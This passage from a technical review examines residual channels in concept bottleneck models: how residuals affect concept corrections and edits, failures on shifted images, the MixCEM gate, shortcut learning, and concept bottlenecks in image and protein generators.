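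PCBM-h comes within about two points of the original model whichever concepts it uses, because the residual can make up the difference between the concept part of the score and any linear classifier on the embedding. Let the matrix C turn an embedding f into concept values, and let w be the weights of g for one class. The concept part of the score is w·(Cf), which equals (Cᵀw)·f and is therefore linear in the embedding. For any linear classifier on the embedding with weights u, a residual with weights u − Cᵀw makes the two parts add up to exactly u·f.

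Without a penalty on r, PCBM-h can fit the training data as well as any linear classifier on the embedding, even if the concept directions are random. For the CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC rows, the original model is itself a linear classifier on the embedding. High accuracy in PCBM-h is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good.

The accuracy of the PCBM alone is more informative. On CIFAR-100, replacing the 170 labelled concepts with 527 text concepts raises it from 52.0% to 60.0% and reduces the residual's contribution from 16.0 points to 9.1. But this accuracy can also mislead when the list of concepts is very long. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* that the projection becomes invertible once there are as many independent concept directions as embedding dimensions. The concept values then contain all the information in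 the embedding, whatever the concepts are called.

### Correcting a concept when the scores are added

In the crow model, the concept part's score is 4c − 2. If glare hides a crow's black wing, c is 0 and this score is −2. Correcting c to 1 always adds 4 to the total score, but whether the answer changes depends on the residual's score for that photograph.

| Residual score | Total before correction | Total after correction |
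|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +2 |
| −1 | −3 | +1 |
| −5 | −7 | −3 |
| +3 | +1 | +5 |

If the residual score is −5, the correction raises the total score by its full amount, but the answer is still no. If the residual score is +3, it had already made up for the missed wing, so the answer was yes before the correction. The correction changes the answer only when the residual score is between −2 and +2.

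Joint training causes a different problem, in which the weight on the concept shrinks as the residual copies it. When g is trained first, it already uses all the information in c, so an exact copy of c in the residual gets no weight, provided the penalty on g is weak. If the penalty holds the concept weight down to 3 when it would otherwise be 4, the residual can add the missing 1 through its own copy of c. It can always form this copy because c is a linear function of the embedding.

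The concept weight also depends on how well the model detects the concept. Suppose only crows have black wings, half the photographs show crows, and c is right for a share q of the crows and the same share of the other birds. The embedding also contains a feature that identifies every crow in the training set. If the score should be +2 for crows and −2 for other birds, fitting the concept part first by least squares gives c a weight of 4(2q − 1), and the unpenalised residual supplies the rest of the score. If glare in a new photograph of a crow makes both c and the other feature wrong, the total score is −2.

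| Share of birds with the right concept value | Concept weight, concept part fitted first | Score after correction | Concept weight, both parts fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | +2 | undetermined |
| 90% | 3.2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| 75% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0 |

Fitting the concepts first is clearly better here, since if both parts were fitted together, corrections would have no effect as soon as the concept detector made mistakes. But fitting the concepts first keeps corrections effective only if the detector is good enough. Below 75% accuracy, the correction no longer changes the answer, even though a black wing identifies a crow with certainty.

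The same example shows why the concept weights can mislead a reader. At 90%, g gives "black wing" a weight of 3.2, and the residual gives its own copy of the concept a weight of −3.2. Until someone makes a correction, the two cancel and the decision depends entirely on the other feature. In practice, the penalty on the residual makes the cancellation incomplete. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that a PCBM-h has the same concept weights as the PCBM inside it, though the net effect of a concept may differ.

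### Order, size and penalty

If the linear residual were fitted first, to the whole embedding, it would already do everything a linear classifier can, leaving little for the concepts to explain.

Shang and colleagues keep the same priority but train both parts in a single run, with two passes over each batch of images. The first pass updates the concept classifier using the concepts alone. The second pass freezes that classifier and trains the residual using the sum of the two scores. The residual never influences the concept classifier, so the concept weights should end up about the same as if the two parts were fitted one after the other. Debot and Marra's gradient-detaching models, which barely raised the SIS, imitate this scheme.

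Shang and colleagues use a small set of learned directions in CLIP's embedding space as the residual, instead of a predictor on the whole embedding. They standardise each direction's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which prevents extreme values from dominating. They then convert the directions into named concepts one at a time. An extra loss pulls a direction towards the most similar words in a list of candidates, and the direction then joins the concept part. Training continues with the remaining residual directions, and the process repeats until none is left.

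Limiting the number of directions restricts the residual only if that number is small compared with the number of classes. When Shang and colleagues attached such a residual to another concept model on CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off at about 15 directions. With ten classes, ten directions are enough to express any linear residual, so the levelling-off is weak evidence about how many concepts were missing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 15 directions would restrict the residual.

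The penalty on the residual's weights offers finer control. With no penalty, PCBM-h can match the linear classifier on the embedding, and as the penalty grows, the model approaches the PCBM. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a value of 0.01 throughout. They acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest that future work limit it explicitly. A designer could also try several penalty values and measure accuracy and the response to corrections at each.

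The residual is easy to switch off, because dropping r leaves exactly the original PCBM. On CIFAR-100 with labelled concepts, this lowers accuracy from 68.0% to 52.0%. Predictions with and without r must therefore differ on at least 16% of images, so the SIS, with the residual's score set to zero, is at most 84%. On CIFAR-10, it is at most 90.6%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also examined which predictions the residual changed on these two datasets. Most were ones where the PCBM had low confidence and was probably wrong, while confident predictions stayed the same. The researchers report that every change fixed a mistake. Taken literally, this means the residual never replaced one wrong class with another, which would be surprising with 100 classes. The comparison also covers only uncorrected predictions. Even when the residual and a confident concept part favor the same class, the residual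 may keep a correction to the concept part from changing the prediction.

### Editing the concept weights

A correction changes one decision, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues were more interested in edits that change the model for all images, which they tested on PCBM and PCBM-h. In a typical scenario, every table in the training images appears with a dog, while the test images show tables with cats. The model may have learned to use the dog to recognise the table, so the edit sets the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. A second version also increases the remaining positive weights for "table" so that the total positive weight is the same as before the edit.

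The table gives the average accuracy on the affected class, calculated from the paper's results for the ten scenarios. The last column shows what retraining on images from the new setting achieves. (The paper's summary table gives 68.6% instead of 67.7% for the PCBM with the concept removed, and 86.1% instead of 84.5% for the retrained PCBM-h.)

| Model | Unedited | Concept removed | Removed and rescaled | Retrained on new images |
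|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 65.8% | 67.7% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| PCBM-h | 65.5% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 84.5% |

Removing and rescaling achieves 46% of the gain from retraining in the PCBM, but only 31% in PCBM-h. The researchers suggest that the residual still holds information about the dog. This is plausible, but that information should also weaken removal alone, which helped both models about equally. Rescaling may also have less effect in PCBM-h because it enlarges only the concept part of the score, to which the residual also contributes. With ten scenarios and at most about 50 test images of the affected class in each, the evidence can't separate these explanations.

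The residual sometimes lowered accuracy even before any edit. In one scenario, the training images showed keyboards with dogs and the test images showed them with cats. The PCBM recognised 62% of the keyboards, while PCBM-h recognised only 40%. After removal and rescaling, they recognised 72% and 56%.

In a user study, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers chose the concepts to remove. In each of nine scenarios with text concepts, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy or the misleading feature in the training images. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Their edits were evaluated on both kinds of model.

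| Model | Unedited | Random removal | Removal by users | Greedy removal | Retrained on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| PCBM-h | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

Random removal deleted as many concepts as the user had and slightly reduced accuracy. Greedy removal used the test images to pick the most helpful deletion at each step. All 30 participants improved the average accuracy, and eight improved it in every scenario. For PCBM-h, the users' choices raised accuracy from 52.0% to 78.8% on keyboards, which had always appeared with cats in training, but made no difference on paintings, which had appeared with lamps.

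Editing gained 9.9 points for the PCBM and 9.4 for PCBM-h in this study, so the residual hardly reduced the benefit. The text concepts may have left less for the residual to learn than the labelled concepts did in the first experiment. The users also removed several concepts instead of one, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

An edit should come after the residual has been fitted. If someone removes "dog" and then refits the residual on the same training images, where every table appears with a dog, the residual can learn the connection again. Without a penalty, it would restore the original linear classifier exactly, so the edit would not change the model's predictions.

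### Training a post-hoc model for corrections

In 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga tested how PCBM-h responds when a person corrects the concepts of a single image, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues' editing results do not show. He used the 22-concept bird data and post-hoc models built from a trained black box. He counts both PCBM and PCBM-h, in their original form, among the models that did not respond properly to corrections. Keeping the concept weights fixed while fitting the residual was evidently not enough to make PCBM-h respond properly.

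Adding the correction loss, L_int, improved the response to corrections in both models. He gave the loss a weight of 10 and published the results as curves. He reports that, across all the kinds of model he tested, the loss often improved this response without lowering task or concept accuracy.

The crow example suggests that L_int should act on the concept part as well as the residual. If g learns from true concept values, "black wing" gets a weight of 4 even when the detector is right for only 60% of birds, and correcting this concept for the glare photograph brings its score to +2. If g stays frozen at a weight of 0.8 and L_int trains only the residual, the corrected score is only −1.2.

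For concept scores without a fixed range, Espinosa Zarlenga uses +5 for yes and −5 for no. These values are reasonable for logits but may lie far outside the range of a projection, so percentiles of each concept's projections would be safer.

L_int also needs true concept values for the training images, which removes one of the main advantages of a post-hoc model. On CUB, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that an ordinary bottleneck on the same frozen network needed about 20 times as many concept labels as a PCBM to reach similar accuracy. A compromise would be to compute L_int on a small labelled subset. This might work reasonably well with few concepts, since g then has few weights to learn, but a residual fitted to the whole embedding could easily overfit the subset.

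The later paper *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a covariance matrix instead of a residual to a trained bottleneck, so that correcting one concept also updates related ones. Under corrections, this improved both concept and task accuracy over the ordinary bottleneck. For the first few corrections, it was less effective than a model that had learned the covariance from the start. Including corrections when training the covariance raised task accuracy above that model's after about 20 corrections, but made training much slower.

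That method has no residual. In principle, one could also fit the Gaussian update of Marcou and colleagues to a frozen model by estimating a covariance between the model's concept values and a set of residual values.

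## Checking corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Every intervention curve so far came from test images that resembled the training images. In use, a camera may be noisy, or an X-ray may come from a machine not represented in the training data. The concept predictor makes more mistakes on such images, so people have more to correct. But a correction replaces only the named concept's value, while the residual is still computed from the unfamiliar image. Corrections that work well on familiar images can therefore work badly on unfamiliar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, call this failure leakage poisoning.

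### A correction that leaves a strange residual in place

In the earlier crow task, a crow must have both a black wing and a black bill. The named concept c records the wing, and only the residual r records the bill. Half of all birds have a black wing, half have a black bill, and the two features are independent. On familiar photographs, r is 1 for a black bill and 0 for any other, so the score 2c + 2r − 3 is above zero only for crows.

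Residual dimensions often have no fixed range, so noise can produce values that never occurred in training.

| Photograph | Predicted c | r | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow, glare on the wing | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Crow, noisy image | 0 | −2 | −7 | −5 |
| Bird without a black wing, noisy image | 1 | 4 | +7 | +5 |

In the last row, the birdwatcher confirmed that the wing is not black, which rules out a crow, but the model still classifies the bird as a crow. In bottleneck mode, with r at its training average of 0.5, this bird's corrected score would be −2. The noisy crow's corrected score would be 0, which is appropriate because only half of the birds with black wings are crows.

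Restricting the residual unit r to 0 or 1 would limit the damage. The corrected bird in the last row would then score at most −1, although the model could still miss the noisy crow.

### Corrections on noisy photographs

In their main test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues changed up to 10% of the colour values in each test image to their minimum or maximum. An appendix gives the default as 0.1%, which is probably a mistake for the fraction 0.1. They then corrected randomly chosen concepts, by group where groups were known, and averaged the results over three training runs.

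The table shows species accuracy on CUB with all 112 concepts. PCBM and PCBM-h are the post-hoc models without and with a residual.

| Share of groups corrected | Strict bottleneck, normal | Strict bottleneck, noisy | PCBM, normal | PCBM, noisy | PCBM-h, normal | PCBM-h, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.0% | 14.4% | 69.0% | 3.8% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 38.3% | 77.0% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 9.8% |
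| 80% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 84.8% | 74.5% | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 83.5% | 83.8% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

The strict bottleneck recovers completely after a full correction, because its label predictor then receives nothing that depends on the image. Comparing the two post-hoc models shows the residual's effect most clearly. After full correction, the residual raises accuracy by 4.6 points on normal photographs but lowers it by 33.5 points on noisy ones, a drop well beyond the spread of 7 to 10 points between training runs. If only normal photographs were tested, PCBM-h, the model with the residual, would appear to be the better of the two.

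The researchers also tested hybrids, concept embedding models and two related models, IntCEM and ProbCBM. IntCEM trains an embedding model on sampled sequences of corrections. ProbCBM represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, and a correction substitutes a learned average that is the same for every image. Besides CUB, the researchers used the 22-concept bird dataset, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and both versions of AwA2.

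Concept embedding models remained much less accurate on noisy images than on normal ones even after full correction, because the network computes both of a concept's vectors from the noisy image. Noisy and normal images still formed separate clusters when the researchers projected the fully corrected bottleneck values onto a plane. Such projections can distort distances, so the accuracy figures are stronger evidence.

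This comparison does not show whether the correction loss, L_int, helps on shifted images, because none of the hybrids was trained with it. L_int uses familiar training images, so it cannot directly control residual values that first appear after training.

### A minimum standard for corrected accuracy

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a standard called bounded intervenability. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only those corrected values and no image, even when the model's input image is unfamiliar. When every concept is correct, this minimum is the reference score T for a sufficiently flexible label predictor.

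To estimate the minimum for partial corrections, they trained a small network on true concepts and masked each value with a probability of 25%. This hides 28 of the 112 concepts on average, so the network hardly ever trains on examples where most values are missing, and its estimate for the first few corrections is probably too low. The estimate is more reliable towards the end of the curve, where few values are missing.

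### How MixCEM suppresses the residual

The Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), which the same paper introduces, splits each concept's representation into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. Concept i has two learned vectors, c̄_i⁺ for "present" and c̄_i⁻ for "absent", which are the same for all images. Two linear functions of the image features supply the residual vectors r_i⁺(x) and r_i⁻(x). The model combines them as

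v_i⁺ = c̄_i⁺ + (1 − H(p̂_i)) · r_i⁺(x),

v_i⁻ = c̄_i⁻ + (1 − H(p̂_i)) · r_i⁻(x),

where p̂_i is the predicted probability of the concept and H is its entropy in bits. The entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for a probability of 0.5, so the factor 1 − H acts as a gate that closes as uncertainty grows. A linear label predictor receives the mixture p̂_i v_i⁺ + (1 − p̂_i) v_i⁻ for every concept.

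Correcting a concept to "yes" sets p̂_i to 1 in the mixture, which selects v_i⁺. The gate must keep using the entropy of the original prediction, because the corrected value has zero entropy and would let the whole residual through.

The design relies on concept predictions being more uncertain for unfamiliar images, as the researchers found for noisy birds. Suppose the fixed vector for "black wing" adds 2 points to the crow score, and the residual from a noisy image would subtract 4 without the gate. If the model originally gave the black wing a probability of 0.3, the gate is 0.12, so the residual subtracts about 0.5 and the corrected concept adds 1.5 points overall. If the original probability was 0.01, the gate is 0.92 and the corrected concept lowers the score by 1.7.

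The gate therefore fails when the model is confident but wrong. To reduce overconfidence, each concept's logit z is rescaled to az + b after training, with a and b chosen on validation images. Because those images are familiar, the rescaled probabilities may still be too confident on shifted images.

Training minimises

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ_c L_C(p̂, c) + λ_p L_Y(f(c̄), y).

The first two terms are the usual task and concept losses. In the third, c̄ is the bottleneck built from only the true concept values and the fixed vectors, whereas L_int leaves the residual in place. The selected λ_p was 1 for every main dataset except CIFAR-10, where it was 0.1.

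Training also uses RandInt at its usual rate of 25% and randomly drops some of the residual vectors. At inference, the model averages 50 predictions, each made with a different random selection of residual vectors.

### What MixCEM gained

On normal images, MixCEM was about as accurate as a concept embedding model on both versions of CUB (76.5% against 76.7% with all concepts, 74.5% against 74.4% with 22). It was 1.4 points less accurate on the nine-concept animal dataset. Its mean concept AUC on CUB with all concepts was 88.0%, well below the hybrid's 94.5%.

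Corrections on noisy images worked much better with MixCEM. On the nine-concept animals, the paper reports accuracy gains of up to about 48% over the concept embedding model and 41% over IntCEM. MixCEM's accuracy curves stayed near or above the estimated minimum on every dataset except CIFAR-10 and, briefly, CelebA, both of which have noisy concept labels. On some incomplete datasets, it exceeded the minimum once all concepts were corrected, so its residual still supplied useful information despite the noise. However, it did not always regain the accuracy it had on normal images.

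MixCEM's advantage was much smaller before corrections. On the bird dataset with 22 concepts, it identified the species in 29.7% of photographs with 5% noise, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Both models reach about 74% on normal photographs.

The researchers repeated the tests with blurred, shrunken, rotated and rescaled images. When all concepts were corrected on images shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the concept embedding model and IntCEM.

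In another test, models learned to judge whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits exceeded a quarter of its maximum, with only five of the digits as concepts. The test images used photographs of house numbers instead of handwritten digits. After all five concepts were corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 3 points above ProbCBM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 31 above the concept embedding model's. The 31-point gap probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers had trouble getting concept embedding models to perform well on this task.

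It is less clear which part of MixCEM is responsible for the gain. Lowering λ_p made corrections less effective on both normal and noisy images. Residual dropout made little difference on the 22-concept birds but helped on CelebA, and the rescaled probabilities helped on noisy images but weren't essential. None of these experiments removed the gate. IntCEM, which has no gate but trains on corrected predictions, also responded better to corrections on noisy images than the concept embedding model did. The training losses may therefore account for much of the gain.

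If so, an ordinary hybrid might benefit from a similar loss, computed with true concepts and a constant in place of the residual. This loss would at least make bottleneck mode a good fallback, but an unusual residual could still change the decision when the model uses it.

### Shortcuts that no correction can remove

A residual can also fail when its values look ordinary. Suppose nearly all the crows in the training photographs stand in snow and few other birds do. The residual may then learn to detect snow instead of a black bill. A crow in a green field has c = 1 and r = 0, so its score is −1 and the model outputs no. Every named concept is already correct, so the birdwatcher has nothing to correct. MixCEM's gate may not help, since the model's wing prediction can have high confidence.

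Swapping residuals between familiar images shows that the residual affects the prediction, but not whether it records birds' bills or snow.

TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that Koh and colleagues created in 2020, tests for such shortcuts. Each species has its own type of background in the training set, but the backgrounds change in the test set. For example, yellow-headed blackbirds appear on aircraft carriers during training and in saunas during testing.

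Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, with an incomplete concept list, MixCEM was over 10 points more accurate than IntCEM on the new backgrounds after all the listed concepts were corrected. Both models had received the same true concepts, so the gap suggests that background information still affected IntCEM's decisions. The evidence is indirect because the models also differ in how they represent and weigh the concepts. Training a classifier to predict the background from the residual would be a more direct test.

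In the complete list, however, strict bottlenecks, ProbCBM and hybrids were all more accurate than MixCEM on the new backgrounds before corrections. The researchers suggest that representations shared by all images block background information. That could explain the results of strict bottlenecks and ProbCBM, but not those of hybrids, whose residual is not restricted in this way.

Only MixCEM and IntCEM stayed above the minimum standard on both versions of the dataset. The strict bottleneck did not, even though it has no residual, so falling below the standard does not prove that a residual is at fault. The background can also cause errors in the predicted concepts that nobody has corrected.

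In his defence of benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that shortcuts are a limitation of deep networks in general, not only of concept-based models. He considers the concern legitimate, but warns that treating shortcuts as a form of leakage obscures their origin and separates them from the large body of research on robustness.

He is right about the cause, since an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs would also learn to look for snow. Remedies from robustness research, such as training for good accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, should apply to residual models too. But he does not address what happens after a correction. In a strict bottleneck, a shortcut can affect the decision only through the predicted concept values, so correcting all of them removes its influence from that decision. With a residual, the influence remains even after all the concept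 values are corrected. His reply is therefore adequate for someone choosing between a residual model and a black box, but not between a residual model and a strict bottleneck.

### Checks before relying on corrections

The test set should include the input changes that are likely in use, at several strengths. Labelled images from another camera, hospital or season are better than artificial noise. A person should also label some of the shifted images again, because the simulated expert in these experiments knows every true value, even when the image is too small to show the length of a bird's bill. The test should not correct any concept that a person can't make out. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may not fully block a harmful residual in that case.

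The next step is to plot intervention curves for normal and shifted images, with the residual on and in bottleneck mode. If the full model is less accurate than bottleneck mode after the same corrections, the residual hurts accuracy on those images more than it helps. On the noisy bird images, PCBM-h reached 50.3% accuracy after full correction. Switching off its residual would leave a PCBM, which reached 83.8%.

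A deployed model could make this switch automatically when its residual values lie far outside their training range. The threshold needs testing on shifted images, because a strict threshold also discards useful residuals. A gate like MixCEM's lets the residual through when a concept prediction is confident, even if it is wrong, so a useful test would count how many of the wrong concept predictions on shifted images are confident.

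Neither safeguard detects the snow shortcut, because r = 0 is an ordinary value and the wing prediction may have no uncertainty. To test for this shortcut, one can set every concept to its true value, change the background behind each bird and count how many decisions change. If editing the images is impractical, one can compare accuracy between groups after every concept is corrected. If accuracy is 95% for crows in snow and 60% for crows elsewhere, further concept corrections will not close the gap, and the model should be trained on photographs of crows in other places.

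## Residual channels in image and protein generators

Unlike a classifier with a complete concept list, an image generator needs a residual. Its output is the whole image, so the label Y in the definition of incompleteness is the image X itself, and I(Y;X|C) becomes H(X|C), the uncertainty about the image that remains once the concepts are known. Eight yes-or-no attributes of a face have 256 combinations, so a generator that received nothing else could produce at most 256 faces. Another channel has to supply the pose, the background and all other details.

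Users of image and protein generators change a concept to get a new output rather than to correct a mistake. A user who sets "smiling" to yes wants a new image with a smile and everything else unchanged, so a good test has to check both the requested attribute and the others.

### Known and unknown embeddings

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, added a bottleneck to three kinds of generator:

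- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short vector and decodes it again. The bottleneck is the first layer of the decoder.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to fool a second network that tries to recognise generated images. The bottleneck's output is the generator's input.
- A diffusion model removes noise from an image in many steps, usually with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image's representation and then enlarges it. The bottleneck comes after the middle block.

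As in a concept embedding model, the network represents each named concept i by a vector w_i, which mixes a "present" vector and an "absent" vector according to the concept's predicted probability ĉ_i.

The residual is an extra unlabeled vector, the unknown embedding w_(k+1). It is as wide as each of the k concept embeddings, so with eight concepts it makes up a ninth of the bottleneck. To add a smile, the user sets ĉ_i for that concept to 1, and the unknown embedding stays the same.

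Training minimises L_task + αL_con + βL_orth, where L_task is the generator's usual loss and L_con is the concept loss. The orthogonality loss for one image is

L_orth = (1/k) Σ_i |cos(w_i, w_(k+1))|.

It is zero when the unknown embedding is perpendicular to every concept embedding, though perpendicular vectors can still hold the same information.

Unlabelled information can also reach the output in other ways. The two vectors for "smiling" depend on the image, so they can also describe hair or background. In diffusion models, the U-Net normally has skip connections that carry details around the middle block, and L_orth doesn't affect them. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces the middle of the U-Net with a concept bottleneck, which unlabelled details can bypass if the U-Net keeps its skip connections.

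### Steering success and image quality

To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues trained classifiers on real images to recognise each concept with at least 98% accuracy. For each concept, they collected 1,000 generated images that lacked it, turned the concept on, regenerated the images and counted how many now had it. The baselines were conditional generators, which receive the attributes as an extra input or use a classifier to guide generation. The table gives the best baseline's success rate, then the bottleneck model's.

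| Generator | CUB, 10 concepts | CelebA, 8 concepts | CelebA, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 18.5% / 21.3% | 9.2% / 25.6% | 2.9% / 23.1% |
| Diffusion model | 2.7% / 14.8% | 7.2% / 13.8% | 5.4% / 12.6% |
| VAE | 1.2% / 10.7% | 5.9% / 16.3% | 5.3% / 15.5% |

The bottleneck GAN has the higher overall success rate in every comparison, but even in its best result about three requests in four fail. Its success also varies widely between concepts, from 53.7% for "male" to 8.2% for "mouth open", where the conditional GAN ACGAN reached 13.5%. ACGAN also did better when the researchers changed five attributes at once, with 55.0% against 36.0% for the bottleneck GAN.

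Adding the bottleneck hardly changed image quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. On CelebA, the FID went from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2, a GAN, from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model, and from 8.4 to 8.2 for the VAE.

However, the steering measure depends only on the requested attribute, so a generator that produced the same smiling face for every request for a smile would score 100%.

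### Evidence for the orthogonality loss

Ismail and colleagues removed parts of the bottleneck GAN one at a time.

| Version | Steering success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 25.6% |
| Without the orthogonality loss | 19.9% |
| Without the unknown embedding | 16.5% |
| Without the concept loss | 11.0% |

The orthogonality loss therefore has some experimental support. The gain of 5.7 points is much larger than the complete model's spread of 0.5 over three runs, although the paper reports no spread for the other versions. The test covers only the GAN. It also doesn't show why the loss helped, because the researchers didn't measure how much concept information the unknown embedding held with and without the loss.

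Removing the unknown embedding made steering worse, which is surprising if the main danger is that the residual overrides the concepts. The images also became much worse, with an FID of 44.1, so the classifiers may have failed to recognise attributes in them. The concept embeddings may also have had to encode pose and background, so that switching from "absent" to "present" changed much more than the smile.

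### Proteins

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, whose authors include several of the same researchers, applies the idea to sequences of amino acids. The model learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the visible ones. Of its 718 concepts, 704 are annotations such as organism or molecular function. The other 14, which software computes from the sequence, include electric charge, aromaticity (the combined share of three amino acids that contain rings) and GRAVY, a measure of how water-repellent the protein is.

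Concept i enters the bottleneck as ĉ_i e_i. Unlike the image embeddings, this product can carry only the concept's value, because the learned vector e_i is the same for every protein. A separate network produces an "unknown" vector for each position in the sequence, and a linear layer uses the concepts and this vector to score every amino acid.

This structure makes the residual necessary, because the concept values describe the whole protein and are the same at every position. Without the unknown vectors, the model would predict the same mixture of amino acids everywhere. The structure also limits the effect of a concept. If raising aromaticity adds 2 to the score of tyrosine and nothing to that of glycine, it multiplies the odds of tyrosine against glycine by e² ≈ 7.4 at every hidden position. Where the two were equally likely, tyrosine becomes much more likely, but where the unknown vector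 made it 1,000 times less likely than glycine, it remains very unlikely. This protects positions where tyrosine would ruin the protein, but a residual that also encoded the protein's original aromaticity could block a reasonable change in the same way.

Some repetition of concept information in the unknown vectors may be useful, though. The linear layer trains on true concept values, which describe the hidden amino acids as well as the visible ones. A protein of 100 amino acids with an aromaticity of 10% has ten ring-shaped amino acids. If four of them are visible, the other six must be hidden. To use the concept fully, the model needs the visible count, and only the unknown vectors can supply it. Removing all information about aromaticity from them would make the concept less useful.

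The orthogonality loss is unlikely to achieve that. It penalises the cosine between the unknown vector and the combined concept vector, which has 718 × 2 = 1,436 dimensions. Two random vectors with that many dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02, so a low loss is weak evidence of separation. The paper reports no test of the model without this loss, and acknowledges that concept information can remain in the unknown part.

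The researchers trained models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured prediction quality by perplexity on 10,000 antibodies, where 1 is perfect prediction and 33 is random guessing. At 150 million parameters, the bottleneck model scored 3.20, compared with 2.97 and 4.84 for two ordinary protein models. Larger bottleneck models scored about 2.5 but were no easier to control.

### How well the protein concepts control the sequence

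To test control, the researchers chose sequences with extreme values of one of the 14 computed properties, hid 5% of the amino acids and asked the model to move the property in the opposite direction. It succeeded in nearly every case, over 15% more often than two conditional models, and its average change was three times as large as theirs. When asked to change GRAVY and charge together, it moved both in the right direction 94% of the time.

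The paper puts chance at about 50% for raising aromaticity, which is probably too low. The researchers started from proteins with very little aromaticity and hid the amino acids that reduced it most. Filling those gaps with typical amino acids would usually raise aromaticity without any change to the concept. One of the conditional models had its gaps chosen the same way, so the comparison with it is fair. The other had randomly chosen gaps, and in a separate test, choosing gaps at random was enough to halve the bottleneck model's average effect.

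The researchers also found that the other 13 properties often changed along with the requested one, in patterns similar to the correlations in natural proteins. Some of this is unavoidable, since a protein's charge at pH 6 can hardly change without its charge at pH 7 changing too. Control over one concept therefore can't require keeping all the others fixed.

In a case study, the model redesigned siltuximab, an approved antibody with a large water-repellent patch, by changing at most five amino acids. It lowered GRAVY more than every other method except LaMBO-2, a model trained specifically for that goal. Predictions of antibody structure and surface properties showed little disruption. These results are all computational, and the paper reports no laboratory tests of the redesigned antibodies.

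### Bottlenecks for frozen image generators

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining the generator by inserting a concept-bottleneck autoencoder between two parts of a frozen one. The autoencoder turns the intermediate vector into named concepts plus a 40-dimensional residual, then reconstructs the vector. Existing classifiers label the generated images, so training needs no further labelled photographs.

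The method trains on changed concepts instead of using an orthogonality loss. It switches a random concept, leaves the residual as it was, and penalises the model if a classifier doesn't find the requested value in the new image or finds changes in the other named concepts. This penalty is the generator's counterpart of L_int. It discourages the residual from repeating a concept, because the copy would keep the old value and counteract the change. Adding such losses raised steering success from 6.5% to 20.6% with labels from CLIP, but only from 38.7% to 40.3% with labels from better classifiers.

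The second method, the concept controller, predicts concepts from the intermediate vector but has no bottleneck. It then searches for a small change to that vector that produces the desired prediction. This search also works with the autoencoder's encoder.

| Method | GAN, CUB | GAN, CelebA | Diffusion, CUB | Diffusion, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck trained with the generator | 21.3% | 25.6% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
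| Autoencoder, concept switched directly | 19.9% | 47.1% | 25.8% | 23.1% |
| Autoencoder, with search | 45.1% | 59.9% | 37.3% | 37.5% |
| Concept controller, with search | 49.3% | 50.8% | 45.4% | 41.8% |

The first row repeats the figures of Ismail and colleagues. Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce these with the released code, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The advantage of searching is clearer, since it appears within Kulkarni and colleagues' own experiments. Searching also preserved image quality better. With StyleGAN2 on high-resolution faces, switching concepts directly raised the FID from 7.66 to 9.65, while searching left it almost unchanged at 7.67.

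The most effective steering therefore bypasses the division into concepts and residual. The search can change every copy of a concept in the intermediate vector at once, but it can also change unnamed properties. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that if adding a requested smile also changed the hair colour, their measure would miss the change unless hair colour was a named concept.

They also examined what the residual contained by collecting, for each of its dimensions, the ten images out of 5,000 that activated it most. They found one dimension for sunglasses and another for earrings, neither of which was a named concept. The residual therefore holds some information that the named concepts lack, but this doesn't show whether it also repeats information they contain. Training a classifier to predict "smiling" from the residual alone would test that, as would swapping the residuals of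 a smiling and an unsmiling face. Neither they nor Ismail and colleagues report such a test.

Later in 2025, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues combined named concepts with features a network had learned without labels (*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*). They removed the less useful learned features and reported a 14.5% improvement in steerability across vision-language models and image generation.

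### Measuring side effects in molecules and cells

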